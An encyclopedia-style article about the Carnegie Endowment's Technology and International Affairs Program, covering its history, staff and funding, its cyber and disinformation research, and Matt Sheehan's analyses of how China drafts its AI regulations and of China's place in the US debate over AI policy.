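# The Carnegie Endowment's Technology and International Affairs Program: AI, Cyber Policy and China's AI Rules

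## The program, its people and its origins in cyber policy

The Technology and International Affairs Program (TIA) is a research program of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank that Andrew Carnegie founded in 1910. TIA's staff work on artificial intelligence, cybersecurity, biotechnology and the information environment, which is how people produce, spread and absorb information, including false information. Carnegie's *About the Technology and International Affairs Program* says TIA chose these fields because they are central to world affairs, policy on them is still open to change, and good independent analysis is scarce. Besides publishing, the staff bring rival governments and companies together for private talks.

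A standing notice on the Carnegie Endowment's releases says that it "does not take institutional positions on public policy issues" and that views belong to their authors (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Two TIA fellows can therefore publish opposing views on chip exports or AI regulation, and neither speaks for Carnegie.

Much of the program's recent work concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some of this work takes place in Track 2 dialogues, which are private talks between experts from two countries. Unlike officials in Track 1 diplomacy, these experts do not negotiate for their governments. They can raise ideas that an official could not safely raise, but they cannot commit anyone to them.

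### From a cyber project to a technology program

TIA grew out of a small project on hacking by states. In October 2015 Carnegie hired Tim Maurer from the think tank New America to help lead it (Carnegie Endowment, *Carnegie Appoints Expert for New Cyberpolicy Initiative*, 2015). The project aimed to develop norms for offensive cyber operations, meaning shared expectations about which attacks governments should refrain from. Maurer worked with George Perkovich, a Carnegie vice president, and Ariel Levite, who both also worked on nuclear weapons policy.

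The Carnegie Endowment (2017) announced TIA on March 27, 2017. Perkovich led the new program, which kept the Cyber Policy Initiative and added AI and biotechnology. Denis McDonough, who had just finished four years as President Obama's chief of staff, joined as a senior fellow. On July 17 Carnegie named Katherine (Kate) Charlet, previously the Pentagon's acting deputy assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, as the program's first director (Carnegie Endowment, *Carnegie Names Director for New Technology and International Affairs Program*, 2017). Maurer and Levite continued to run the cyber initiative within the program, and it still attracted large grants. In December 2018 the Carnegie Endowment (2018) reported $2 million for the initiative from the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation.

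Michael Nelson succeeded Charlet. Nelson had started the internet company Cloudflare's global public policy office and earlier worked on technology policy at Microsoft, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Michael R. Nelson*. According to a copy of his LinkedIn profile at Icebreaker Labs, he was director before becoming a senior fellow in June 2021. Marjory Blumenthal, a technology policy researcher from the RAND Corporation, then held the post, from 2021 to 2022 according to the National Academy of Public Administration's *Marjory Blumenthal*.

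Jon Bateman and Arthur Nelson now co-direct the program. Bateman writes on cyber operations, disinformation, AI and what he calls "techno-nationalism". His best-known work is a 2022 book-length study of U.S.-China technological "decoupling". Nelson oversees research development, strategy and operations, and has written mainly on cyber policy.

### Research on cyber conflict and disinformation

The early cyber researchers drew heavily on older subjects. Perkovich and Levite edited *Understanding Cyber Conflict* (2017), whose contributors tested fourteen analogies between cyber conflict and earlier forms of warfare. In *Cyber Mercenaries* (2018), Maurer studied how states use hackers as proxies. In 2019 Levite and Lyu Jinghua, a Chinese scholar then visiting Carnegie, examined whether China and the United States were heading for collaboration or confrontation in cyberspace. The same year, an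 encryption working group convened by Carnegie and Princeton University urged police and privacy advocates to drop their all-or-nothing positions and begin with a narrower problem, access to data stored on a seized phone.

Maurer had meanwhile become interested in banks. In 2016 hackers sent false payment orders from Bangladesh's central bank through SWIFT, the messaging network banks use for transfers. They tried to steal nearly $1 billion and got $81 million. Maurer and Arthur Nelson asked who was responsible for preventing a worse attack, one that could shake confidence in the financial system as a whole. They answered in *International Strategy to Better Protect the Financial System Against Cyber Threats* (2020), the main product of Carnegie's FinCyber project. They developed the strategy with the World Economic Forum and consulted central banks, governments and financial firms.

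Their main finding was that financial regulators, diplomats and security agencies each held part of the problem but seldom worked together, so no one was clearly in charge of it. Maurer and Nelson proposed a division of responsibilities, firmer international norms against attacking financial institutions, and help for countries with weaker defenses. The International Monetary Fund published their article "The Global Cyber Threat" in March 2021, which gave the plan an audience among finance officials.

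Two shorter publications from 2020 covered related risks. Bateman's paper on deepfakes in finance concluded that faked voices and videos could make fraud against people and companies worse but were unlikely to destabilize the financial system of a mature economy. Maurer and Garrett Hinck's primer on cloud security explained to policymakers that moving to a large cloud provider makes most organizations safer but also concentrates risk in a few companies. Levite later worked on this concentration of risk. Carnegie says in its *2024 Annual Report* that his team obtained commitments from seven major cloud providers to adopt a "Cloud Resilience Framework". This is the clearest case among the cyber projects of companies agreeing to do what Carnegie researchers had asked.

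Bateman's other work of 2020, *War, Terrorism, and Catastrophe in Cyber Insurance*, began with a dispute over who pays for a state's cyber attack. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused damage that the White House put at about $10 billion. The food company Mondelez claimed on its property insurance, but its insurer, Zurich, refused to pay, citing a clause that excluded "hostile or warlike action". Bateman examined the wording of such exclusions, the NotPetya disputes and insurers' incentives. He found that the clauses depend on who carried out an attack and whether it amounts to war, both of which are hard to establish for a cyber attack. He also argued that war was a poor proxy for what insurers feared, a single attack that hits thousands of policyholders at once, and that they should write their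 exclusions with such catastrophes in mind.

Events supported the first part of this diagnosis. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court held that the war exclusion did not cover NotPetya losses at the drug maker Merck. By then, the insurance market Lloyd's of London had told its members to explicitly exclude certain state-backed attacks. But the new clauses still depend on attributing an attack to a state, so one of the difficulties Bateman described remains. Neither development is evidence that the courts or Lloyd's relied on the paper.

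Two years later, in *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* (2022), Bateman studied an actual war. Russian hackers mostly had not done the serious damage that many analysts expected during the 2022 invasion. Bateman assessed the publicly known operations by their military value and compared them with Russia's use of missiles, artillery and other conventional force. Disruptive attacks may have helped modestly at the start, especially the hack of the Viasat satellite network in the first hours of the invasion. After that, their effect was negligible compared with that of conventional weapons. Russia could keep up an intense pace of attacks for only a few weeks. Spying was probably the larger part of the cyber effort, and Bateman saw little military benefit from that either.

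He attributed the result to limited Russian capacity, weaknesses elsewhere in the Russian military, and an unusually strong defense by Ukraine with help from foreign governments and companies. The conclusion about spying is less certain because successful espionage tends to stay secret. The paper covers only the first ten months of the war, and later cyberattacks could still cause serious disruption. In December 2023, one cut off service to millions of customers of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator.

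Research on the information environment developed alongside the cyber work. Alicia Wanless led the Partnership for Countering Influence Operations, which brought researchers, technology companies and governments together to improve the evidence on organized propaganda. She now directs its successor, the Information Environment Project. The most practical result of this research was *Countering Disinformation Effectively* (2024), a guide for policymakers by Bateman and Dean Jackson. They drew on hundreds of empirical studies to write ten case studies of countermeasures, ranging from fact-checking and media literacy lessons to changes in recommendation algorithms. For each, they judged how much researchers know about it, how effective it seems, and how easily it scales.

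No measure did well on all three counts. Fact-checks can correct a belief about a specific claim, but they often leave wider attitudes and behavior unchanged. Media literacy training helps people recognize unreliable stories, but it is slow and expensive to bring to a whole population. Bateman and Jackson therefore advised governments to spread their effort across several measures, including slow ones such as support for local journalism. At the launch, Bateman conducted the first interview with Katherine Maher, the new head of the US broadcaster NPR. The Carnegie Endowment calls the event "news-making", though this may be more because of Maher than the guide.

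### The current researchers, and Sheehan's place among them

AI has since become the program's most prominent subject. An older Carnegie Endowment notice, *Carnegie Technology and International Affairs Program*, listed cloud security, influence operations and digital inclusion alongside AI among the program's subjects. By September 2026, several of the program's researchers worked mainly on AI and its politics. Sam Winter-Levy, a senior fellow, studies the geopolitics of AI. Anton Leicht, who studies its political economy, was listed by Carnegie India as a visiting scholar in January 2026 and had become a fellow by September. Scott Singer, also a fellow, specializes in China's AI industry and convenes Track 2 dialogues between American and Chinese experts.

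Alejandro Mayorkas, Secretary of Homeland Security under President Biden, is a visiting scholar. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, who worked on emerging technology and national security, had left his fellowship by September 2026. Corey Hinderstein, a Carnegie vice president, oversees TIA along with the programs on nuclear policy and climate. Perkovich previously oversaw TIA and nuclear policy.

Matt Sheehan, the best-known Carnegie writer on Chinese AI regulation, is formally a senior fellow in the Asia Program rather than TIA, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Matt Sheehan*. He speaks Mandarin, lived in China as a journalist from 2010 to 2016, and then led research on Chinese technology at MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank. The Asia Program added four technology scholars over about five years, including Sheehan and Michael Nelson, the former TIA director.

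The China AI Initiative, which Sheehan and Singer direct together, links the two programs. The Carnegie Endowment's *China AI Initiative* describes it as a project of both. Most of its other researchers hold TIA posts, including recent arrivals Nick Corvino and Lucy Luo, who are visiting researchers, and Zilan Qian and Leia Wang, who are nonresident scholars. Sheehan's studies of how Chinese officials write AI rules are Asia Program work, while his papers with Singer come from both programs.

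### Money, leadership and the claim of independence

TIA's staff write that more than a century of independence serves to "insulate us from the industry and government capture" that constrains others. Carnegie's accounts support much of this claim. In the year to June 2024, Carnegie took in $74.3 million in operating revenue and support and spent $49.9 million on operations. Gifts supplied $54.6 million of the income, and Carnegie's own investments supplied a further $17.3 million. Those investments were worth almost ten times a year's operating expenses, so Carnegie as a whole could survive the loss of any one donor. Revenue from the US government was less than $1 million.

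A single program has less money to fall back on than Carnegie as a whole, and AI companies are among TIA's donors. Carnegie publishes only a range for each donor's total giving that year, across all programs.

| Donor to TIA | Total given to Carnegie, July 2023 to June 2024 | Other purposes of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation | $2 million or more | Four other programs and centers |
| Packard Foundation; Hewlett Foundation | $1 million to $2 million each | Other programs and general support |
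| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation; Tides Foundation | $1 million to $2 million each | None |
| Google | $550,000 to $1 million | Carnegie's Corporate Circle |
| Gates Foundation; Tom Crowley; Princeton University | $250,000 to $550,000 each | None |
| OpenAI; Omidyar Network; Klingenstein and Bole family fund | $100,000 to $250,000 each | None |
| Global Affairs Canada; Royal United Services Institute | $25,000 to $100,000 each | None |

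Carnegie does not list TIA's budget separately in the report, but the donation bands allow a rough estimate. Donors who gave only to TIA contributed at least $3.1 million in total, so OpenAI's gift was less than a tenth of what the program received. Google's could have been up to about a quarter, depending on how much of it went to the Corporate Circle. The chip maker NVIDIA also gave the Corporate Circle between $25,000 and $100,000, not tied to any program.

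Carnegie's rules bar donors from approving drafts, choosing participants or influencing findings, and Carnegie refuses money that amounts to a fee for a service. These rules address direct interference but do less about the subtler pressure of wanting to keep a funder while writing about its products.

The main backer of Sheehan's work is different. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, recommended $597,717 over two years for his project on international AI governance. Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2025) dates that grant to March 2022 and lists a second, of $443,732, in April 2025. Between the two grants, Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, came to Carnegie as a visiting scholar on AI risk, a move he announced in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*. He went on to the AI company Anthropic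 in 2025. Schmidt Futures, the philanthropy of the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, paid for a US-China dialogue on AI, and Carnegie credits that gift to the Asia Program. Schmidt also wrote the foreword to Bateman's study of decoupling.

The closest tie to an AI company was through the Endowment's president, Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar. On January 15, 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) announced that he would step down in July. Six days later Anthropic (2026) announced that he had joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which selects members of the company's board and advises its leadership. Trustees hold no financial stake in Anthropic, but for about six months Cuéllar led an institution whose researchers write about regulating frontier AI while he also had a role in governing a company that builds it. He was also chairing the board of the Hewlett Foundation, one of TIA's larger donors.

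Avril Haines, US Director of National Intelligence from 2021 to 2025, became Carnegie's president in September 2026, according to the World Economic Forum's *Avril Haines*. Carnegie's announcement of her appointment describes a career mainly in government, law and universities. It also mentions a bookstore café in Baltimore, but no AI company.

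## How China makes its AI rules

Between 2021 and 2023 China adopted three binding regulations on algorithms and AI, while the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act. They cover recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in a news or shopping feed; deep synthesis, the Chinese regulatory term for AI-generated or AI-altered text, images, audio and video; and generative AI services such as chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet content regulator, drafted all three.

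Sheehan argues that mid-level officials write China's AI rules, and that scholars, journalists and companies supply many of the ideas. He made this case in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) and then, with more detail on individual provisions, in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024). Both papers dispute the views, often held by foreign commentators, that the rules mean little because the Communist Party can ignore them or that Xi Jinping dictates them.

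### Working backward from the text

Sheehan calls his method "reverse engineering". He starts with a finished regulation, splits it into its terms and requirements, and looks for the earliest trace of each one in state newspapers, academic work, company reports and official documents. He has also talked to people who advised the drafters. The phrase "algorithmic recommendation", for instance, is distinctive enough in Chinese that he could find out when concern about it first appeared in party newspapers.

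Sheehan sorts the results into a four-layer model he calls the policy funnel. The top layer, "real-world roots", holds the economic, political, social and technological conditions that create a problem and limit the possible answers. Below it are Xi's views and party ideology, which shape whether officials see a problem and which solutions they will not consider. In the third layer, the "world of ideas", academics, think tanks, journalists and corporate lobbyists argue over what to do. At the bottom, the party and state bureaucracies turn some of these proposals into binding text. This order is a simplification. Sheehan says regulations often "pinball" between the layers and the process is often ad hoc.

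In this model, Xi sets the direction and can block what he dislikes, but he does not write the rules. Sheehan gives three reasons for this view. State media often describe Xi as directing policy in other fields, but they have not done so for the AI regulations. The rules also lack the uncompromising style of policies that Xi ran personally, such as the "zero COVID" lockdowns. And many provisions can be traced to particular scholars or think tanks. The first two reasons are indirect evidence, since outsiders see little of what happens at the top of the party. The third is stronger because other researchers can check it provision by provision.

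One of the CAC's bureaus drafts the text, sometimes after consulting more than a hundred outside experts, and may let some of them write passages. The bureau circulates the draft inside the CAC and then to other ministries, publishes it for comment, and sends a revised version around the ministries again. Other agencies often sign the final version, and they may want something in return. The final rules on recommendation algorithms, which China's antitrust authority co-signed, included a clause against using algorithms for monopolistic practices that was not in the published draft. Sheehan infers that the authority asked for it.

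### Toutiao, the news app without an editor

The recommendation rules began with a dispute over Toutiao, a news app from ByteDance, the company that later created TikTok. By 2016 Toutiao was the most popular news app in China. An algorithm chose stories to match each user's interests. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that Toutiao was a neutral platform that should not push values on anyone and did not need an editor-in-chief. The same month the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, replied in an editorial that the age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. In September 2017 its website published attacks on recommendation algorithms three days in a row.

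Officials punished the company long before they had a regulation on recommendation algorithms. In December 2017 the CAC's Beijing office summoned Toutiao's managers, who then replaced the app's default feed with a channel promoting party-approved news. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and Zhang apologized. In 2019 the CAC asked an industry alliance to study recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and issued a first, cruder set of content rules. The party's Central Committee put both technologies on its list of legal problems in December 2020. The CAC published draft rules on recommendation algorithms in August 2021, and the final rules took effect in March 2022.

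The rules require platforms to "actively transmit positive energy" and let staff intervene in lists of trending topics. They also give users the right to switch recommendations off. Sheehan attributes the rules to a loss of control: the party had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story, and Toutiao had handed that decision to an algorithm. The chronology supports him, though officials had other complaints, including copyright infringement, vulgar content and misleading medical advertisements.

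### Delivery drivers and Article 20

Article 20 of the same regulation requires platforms that assign work by algorithm to protect workers' pay and rest, which is an unusual concern for a content regulator. Sheehan traced this requirement to "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System", an exposé that the magazine *Renwu* published in September 2020.

About six million people delivered restaurant meals in China at the time, and two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, held 98 percent of the market. Their algorithms set each driver's route, deadline and pay. *Renwu* reported that drivers ran red lights and rode against traffic to meet the deadlines, and that some died. The article relied heavily on the work of Chinese labor sociologists, including Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who had surveyed drivers for years.

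The article spread quickly, and state media joined the criticism. In July 2021 seven government agencies told platforms to replace "the strictest algorithm" with a "moderate" one. The CAC's draft recommendation rules, published a month later, already contained the worker protections.

Sheehan has better evidence for this case than for the others, because advisers involved in the drafting told him that the article and the outcry had led to the provision. An engineering manager at one delivery company told him in July 2022 that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority, and Meituan told the government that its system calculates four delivery times and uses the longest. Sheehan did not study whether drivers' lives improved, but anecdotal evidence suggests that the work stayed grueling. Although the government acted on the public's anger, police often detained the leaders of drivers'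 strikes.

### From "deepfake" to "deep synthesis"

In February 2019 an internet user known as "Face Change Bro" posted a clip from an old television drama in which he had replaced one actress's face with another's. Within two months a legislative committee had proposed a ban on such misuse of a person's likeness. Chinese journalists used American research to explain the technology, and the *Beijing Youth Daily* cited a Carnegie video, "How Should Countries Tackle Deepfakes?", in an article about the clip. The citation is not evidence that Carnegie's work influenced Chinese officials.

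Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat and large video and games businesses, had reason to fear a harsh rule on deepfakes. In a May 2020 report, its research institute called the term "deepfakes" unscientific and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. The institute acknowledged the risks of fraud and misinformation but urged governments not to rush into regulation. Sheehan found no earlier use of "deep synthesis" in Chinese state media. The party's Central Committee was still using "deepfakes" in December 2020, but in January 2022 the CAC put "deep synthesis" in the title of its draft regulation.

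This success may have left Tencent with a broader rule to follow. Officials had worried mainly about face-swapping, but the report described many kinds of AI-generated media. The final regulation covers generated text and even image enhancement. It requires digital watermarks, and conspicuous labels on content that might mislead the public. Sheehan shows that a company's term ended up in the regulation, but not that lobbying put it there. He cannot say how the term entered the drafting, and he allows that the CAC may have planned a broad rule anyway.

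### The algorithm registry

The recommendation rules also created the algorithm registry, a government database in which companies must file information about algorithms with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". They must file within ten working days of launching a service. The public part of a filing gives little more than the algorithm's name, type and purpose, with a short description of how it works. Sheehan learned from a user manual on the CAC's website that companies must also privately list the datasets used in training, disclose any use of biometric or identity data, and upload a security self-assessment. Some companies have made more than five filings for a single app, one for each algorithm in it.

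Sheehan found two possible origins for the registry. The legal scholar Liu Deliang proposed a registry in 2016, after the death of a student who had received bogus medical treatment he found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. Years later, an expert advising the CAC pointed to New York City's directory of algorithms used by city agencies. That directory helps citizens watch their government, whereas the Chinese registry covers private companies. Sheehan sees the same limit throughout China's AI rules, which he says give citizens "meaningful protection from Chinese companies" but none from the party-state.

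At first a filing was only a notification. But in 2023, officials began withholding acceptance of chatbot filings until they were satisfied that the model was safe. This made the registry almost a licensing system, although the new generative AI regulation had not formally changed the filing process.

In October 2023 a standards committee gave companies more detail about what officials wanted when it published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*. Under the draft, objectionable material had to make up less than 4 percent of each training dataset, and more than 90 percent of a model's answers to sensitive prompts, on subjects such as ideology, politics and race, had to be acceptable. The draft also limited refusals, so a company could not pass by having its chatbot decline every political question. A later version added a security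 assessment of the hardware and software behind the model.

A national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has been in force since November 1, 2025. According to a compliance guide by Tech Jacks Solutions, the standard keeps the 90 percent threshold, measured on 1,000 test questions. A model must also refuse at least 95 percent of 300 questions from a list of questions it should not answer. For training data, people check 4,000 sampled items by hand, and an automated scan of a 10 percent sample must find more than 98 percent of that sample compliant. The standard is formally a recommendation, but it becomes mandatory in practice when the CAC relies on it.

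CSET, a Georgetown University research center that translated the standard, considers it unclear how far the stricter measures can be enforced, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly. The registry has not kept many products off the market. Companies filed 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023.

### Separate rules or one law

China tends to write a new rule for each application of AI, an approach called vertical regulation. Horizontal regulation covers all applications of a technology with one law. The Carnegie Endowment's *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance* (2023) used this distinction to compare China with the European Union, whose AI Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk and sets requirements for each.

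Vertical rules can be precise. A requirement to get a person's consent before altering their voice makes sense for deepfakes but not for a news feed. Regulators can also learn from one rule before writing the next. But the rules can become a patchwork that is expensive to comply with. A horizontal law is more predictable, but someone still has to work out what its general requirements mean for each product. In the EU, much of that work falls to standards bodies, where industry has historically had great influence.

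The essay concluded that neither a horizontal nor a vertical approach works well alone. China's registry is a horizontal tool within a vertical system because each new regulation can reuse it. The essay also identified a less attractive advantage of the Chinese rules: some are so vague that officials can use them to demand almost any change from a company. The Boston Global Forum later republished part of the essay.

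### When Beijing tightens and loosens control

The policy funnel helps explain where a provision comes from, but not why Beijing is stricter in some years than in others. In a July 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, Singer and Sheehan argue that China's leaders tighten control over AI when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel behind. The economy matters too, because a strong economy can better withstand a crackdown. Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four eras.

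| Era | Beijing's view of Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Go, 2017 to early 2020 | Still catching up | Annual growth of about 6.5 percent | Heavy investment, little regulation |
| Crackdown, 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States or ahead in key areas | Growth of 8.4 percent in 2021 | Recommendation and deep synthesis rules; broad action against technology companies |
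| Catch-Up, late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind again after ChatGPT | Property crisis; youth unemployment of 21.3 percent in June 2023 | Softer generative AI rules; national AI law delayed |
| Crossroads, since early 2025 | Confident again after the release of DeepSeek-R1 | Still weak | Labeling rules and closer supervision of DeepSeek, but no settled direction |

The 2023 generative AI regulation is their best example. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the CAC and its partners signed the deep synthesis rules, and officials decided they needed new ones. The CAC's April 2023 draft required companies to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, which no developer of a large language model could guarantee. Scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes, and Baidu lobbied quietly. The final version in July adopted many of the scholars' suggestions.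 The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, signed it directly after the CAC and ahead of five other agencies, which suggested that economic growth now carried more weight. Sheehan had promised a third paper in his series, on these debates, and the 2025 paper covers some of that material.

The thesis fits this episode better than it fits the whole period. It rests on only four eras, and growth was healthy in the first without leading to a crackdown, so the explanation depends mostly on technological confidence. Drafting is also slow, so work on a rule can begin in an earlier era than the one in which it is issued. Sheehan dates the start of the campaign that produced the recommendation rules to 2016 and 2017, when, according to the thesis, Beijing wanted growth above all. Singer and Sheehan treat the labeling rules of March 2025, which require visible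 labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated content, as an early sign of renewed control. But the CAC had published a draft in September 2024, months before DeepSeek-R1 restored Beijing's confidence.

Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar at the University of Southern California, questions how strict the rules are. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, she argues that the generative AI measures offer the public little protection and serve largely to signal the state's support for the industry. She considers this leniency strategic, and warns that it could allow serious accidents. Her view conflicts with Sheehan's claim that the rules give citizens meaningful protection from companies. Sheehan has shown that companies changed products in response to the recommendation rules, but his evidence is mostly about how officials wrote the rules, and less of it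 covers how often they punish violations.

### The delayed AI law and the rules on AI companions

In his 2023 paper, Sheehan also expected China's narrow AI rules to lead to a broad AI law, just as its narrow internet rules had led to the Cybersecurity Law in 2017, but faster. The State Council, China's cabinet, had just announced that it would prepare a draft AI law. Sheehan thought a draft could appear in late 2023 or 2024, followed by six to eighteen months of revision.

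China still had no unified national AI law as of November 3, 2026, when an NDRC official again promised to speed up legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). In March the head of the legislature's standing committee had promised only more research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions for 2026* (2026). The State Council went further in May and put accelerating "comprehensive AI legislation" on its agenda, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026).

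So Sheehan was wrong about the timing, though he may still be right about the outcome. The world of ideas has produced proposals for the law. Chinese scholars had one ready by August 2023, when DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) gathered foreign specialists' comments on it. Researchers at Zhejiang University published another in October 2026. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) reports that it is meant to reduce duplicate compliance work and the burden on small companies. Cities and provinces are also writing AI laws, which *AI立法地方探路* (2026), in the state-run magazine 瞭望 (*Outlook*), described as scouting the way for later national rules.

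In the meantime Beijing has kept regulating one application at a time. A draft revision of the road traffic law includes a chapter on autonomous vehicles, as Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported in August. The clearest recent case is AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or romantic partner. Singer and Sheehan (2026) warned in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* that the draft rules could impose significant new burdens on companies. Five agencies, including the CAC and the NDRC, issued the final version on April 10, 2026, and gave companies until July 15 to comply, according to Digital Doppelganger's *Beijing Is Watching Your Chatbot Girlfriend* (2026).

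Companies may not design a companion to make users emotionally dependent or to replace their real relationships, and minors get extra protection. Like the rules on delivery work, these rules address a social concern and are loosely worded. Just Security found it unclear what counts as "sustained emotional interaction", the feature that brings a service under the rules, and noted that companies are left to judge much of this themselves. China's three leading AI companies responded in roughly the same way, first removing custom characters built purely for companionship and leaving their general-purpose assistants alone.

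## China in the American AI debate: regulation, safety talks and chip controls

American opponents of AI regulation often point to China. They assume that China does not restrain its AI companies, so they argue that American rules would slow only American companies and the United States would lose its lead.

Politicians usually cite America's lead over China without making the claim about China's rules. In May 2026 President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI hours before the ceremony. "We're leading China," he told reporters, adding that he didn't want anything to get in the way. David Sacks, the administration's AI adviser in 2025, argued that a patchwork of state laws could make America lose the race. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that a moratorium on AI development would give up the American edge, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium'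 is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a Global Times article citing Reuters. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, came closest to making the claim about China's rules. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported his prediction that China would win the race, partly because of looser regulation, though he soon softened it.

### Would regulation cost America its lead?

China regulates its AI companies, contrary to the claim that it leaves them alone. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, counts more than half a dozen binding national regulations, which he calls the most burdensome in the world. Chinese developers must register and test a chatbot before the public can use it. The order Trump signed in June set up only a voluntary program, in which the government tests powerful models thirty days before release.

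Defenders of the argument can reply that these are the wrong kind of rules. They began as censorship, they do not bind the state, and officials softened the generative AI regulation in 2023 to help industry. A chatbot could give acceptable answers about politics and still help someone make a pathogen. Singer, Elmgren and Guest write in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025) that China's domestic policy included no rigorous safety testing of frontier models as of June 2025. Sheehan answers that the rules have since spread to labeling, psychological harm and job losses. But none of those rules limits dangerous capabilities, so defenders can still make the narrower claim that Beijing has controlled what chatbots tell the public far more than how dangerous companies' models may be.

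American rules would probably burden foreign companies too. In a December 2025 Carnegie discussion of Sacks's proposal, Bateman pointed out that most state AI laws govern traditional matters within the state's borders, such as employment discrimination. He found few glaring examples of overreach and thought the urgency "questionable at best". Such laws also apply to foreign companies doing business in the state, and they have little to do with training a frontier model. Sacks's worry is more justified for rules aimed at frontier developers, since most of the companies they cover are American.

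Sheehan's main evidence is that Chinese companies narrowed the American lead after China began regulating generative AI. When the regulation took effect in mid-2023, the best Chinese models were far behind. Testing then delayed some companies for months, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. By early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released models good enough to knock hundreds of billions of dollars off the value of American technology stocks. Sheehan thinks talent, capital and computing power matter far more than policy, and he does not credit the regulations for this progress. He thinks China limited the damage they did by writing narrow rules quickly and revising them often. Regulators also learned from years of meetings with companies, which made enforcement more reasonable.

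This is good evidence that a country can require testing and still compete, but it doesn't show how much faster China would have caught up without the rules. It also doesn't refute Johnson's argument, which was about a moratorium. China made companies test models before release but never told them to stop training new ones.

Three years earlier, Chinese regulation had been an argument for American regulation. In April 2023, the week the CAC published its draft generative AI rules, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer publicly launched an effort to regulate AI, based on a framework he had been circulating for months. He considered the draft a wake-up call and did not want China to "write the rules of the road", according to Senate Democrats' *Schumer Launches Major Effort To Get Ahead Of Artificial Intelligence*. In June he warned that the Communist Party could "set the rules of the game for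 AI", according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*. Schumer was right that China was regulating, but his fear that its rules would become the world's was less justified, because so much of their content serves party censorship. His effort produced a policy roadmap in May 2024 but no comprehensive law.

By September 2026 the argument had shifted from regulating AI to slowing it down. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears: America must slow down before it builds something it cannot control, but it can't unless China does, and China won't. This argument depends less on China's existing rules than on whether its leaders fear the same dangers.

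### Does China worry about catastrophic risk?

Chinese scientists began to voice such fears around 2020. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan 2024) traces the fears from research papers into party documents. In 2021 Gao Wen, the head of a major AI laboratory and the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI, coauthored a paper on machines that improve themselves until they far surpass people, and warned that the default result would be catastrophic. Andrew Yao, China's most respected computer scientist, signed a 2023 paper that raised the possibility of human extinction. These opinions matter more in China than they might elsewhere, because academics often sit on bodies that advise the government.

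In July 2024 the party leadership called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety, in a policy blueprint it issues about every five years. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the phrase could have referred to censorship. Sheehan thought it referred to large-scale threats to the public, because it appeared beside disaster relief, drug safety and biosecurity, while a separate section dealt with AI-generated content. But an official explainer listed jobs and privacy among AI's risks and did not mention extreme risks. The article is strong evidence that influential scientists were worried, but weaker evidence of what party leaders feared or would do.

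In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a set of AI Safety Commitments organized by a government-backed think tank. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) compared them with the commitments that mostly Western companies had made at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Both include red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and openness about a model's capabilities and limits. Some of the wording is identical. The Chinese text has more on data security and open-source models, but it lacks red lines, the central element of the Seoul text. Red lines are dangerous capabilities that a company names in advance, along with the steps it will take if a model reaches them.

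Singer noted that the same industry alliance had drawn up a pledge in 2019 and 2020 that foreshadowed binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so the promises may signal future policy. They don't show how the companies behave now, because both sets are voluntary and Singer compared only what the companies signed.

In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest studied it through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents and media reports. They found that it is a coalition rather than a new agency. Its members include state-backed laboratories and Tsinghua University, where it has its address and telephone number. Its leading figures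 include Yao and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying.

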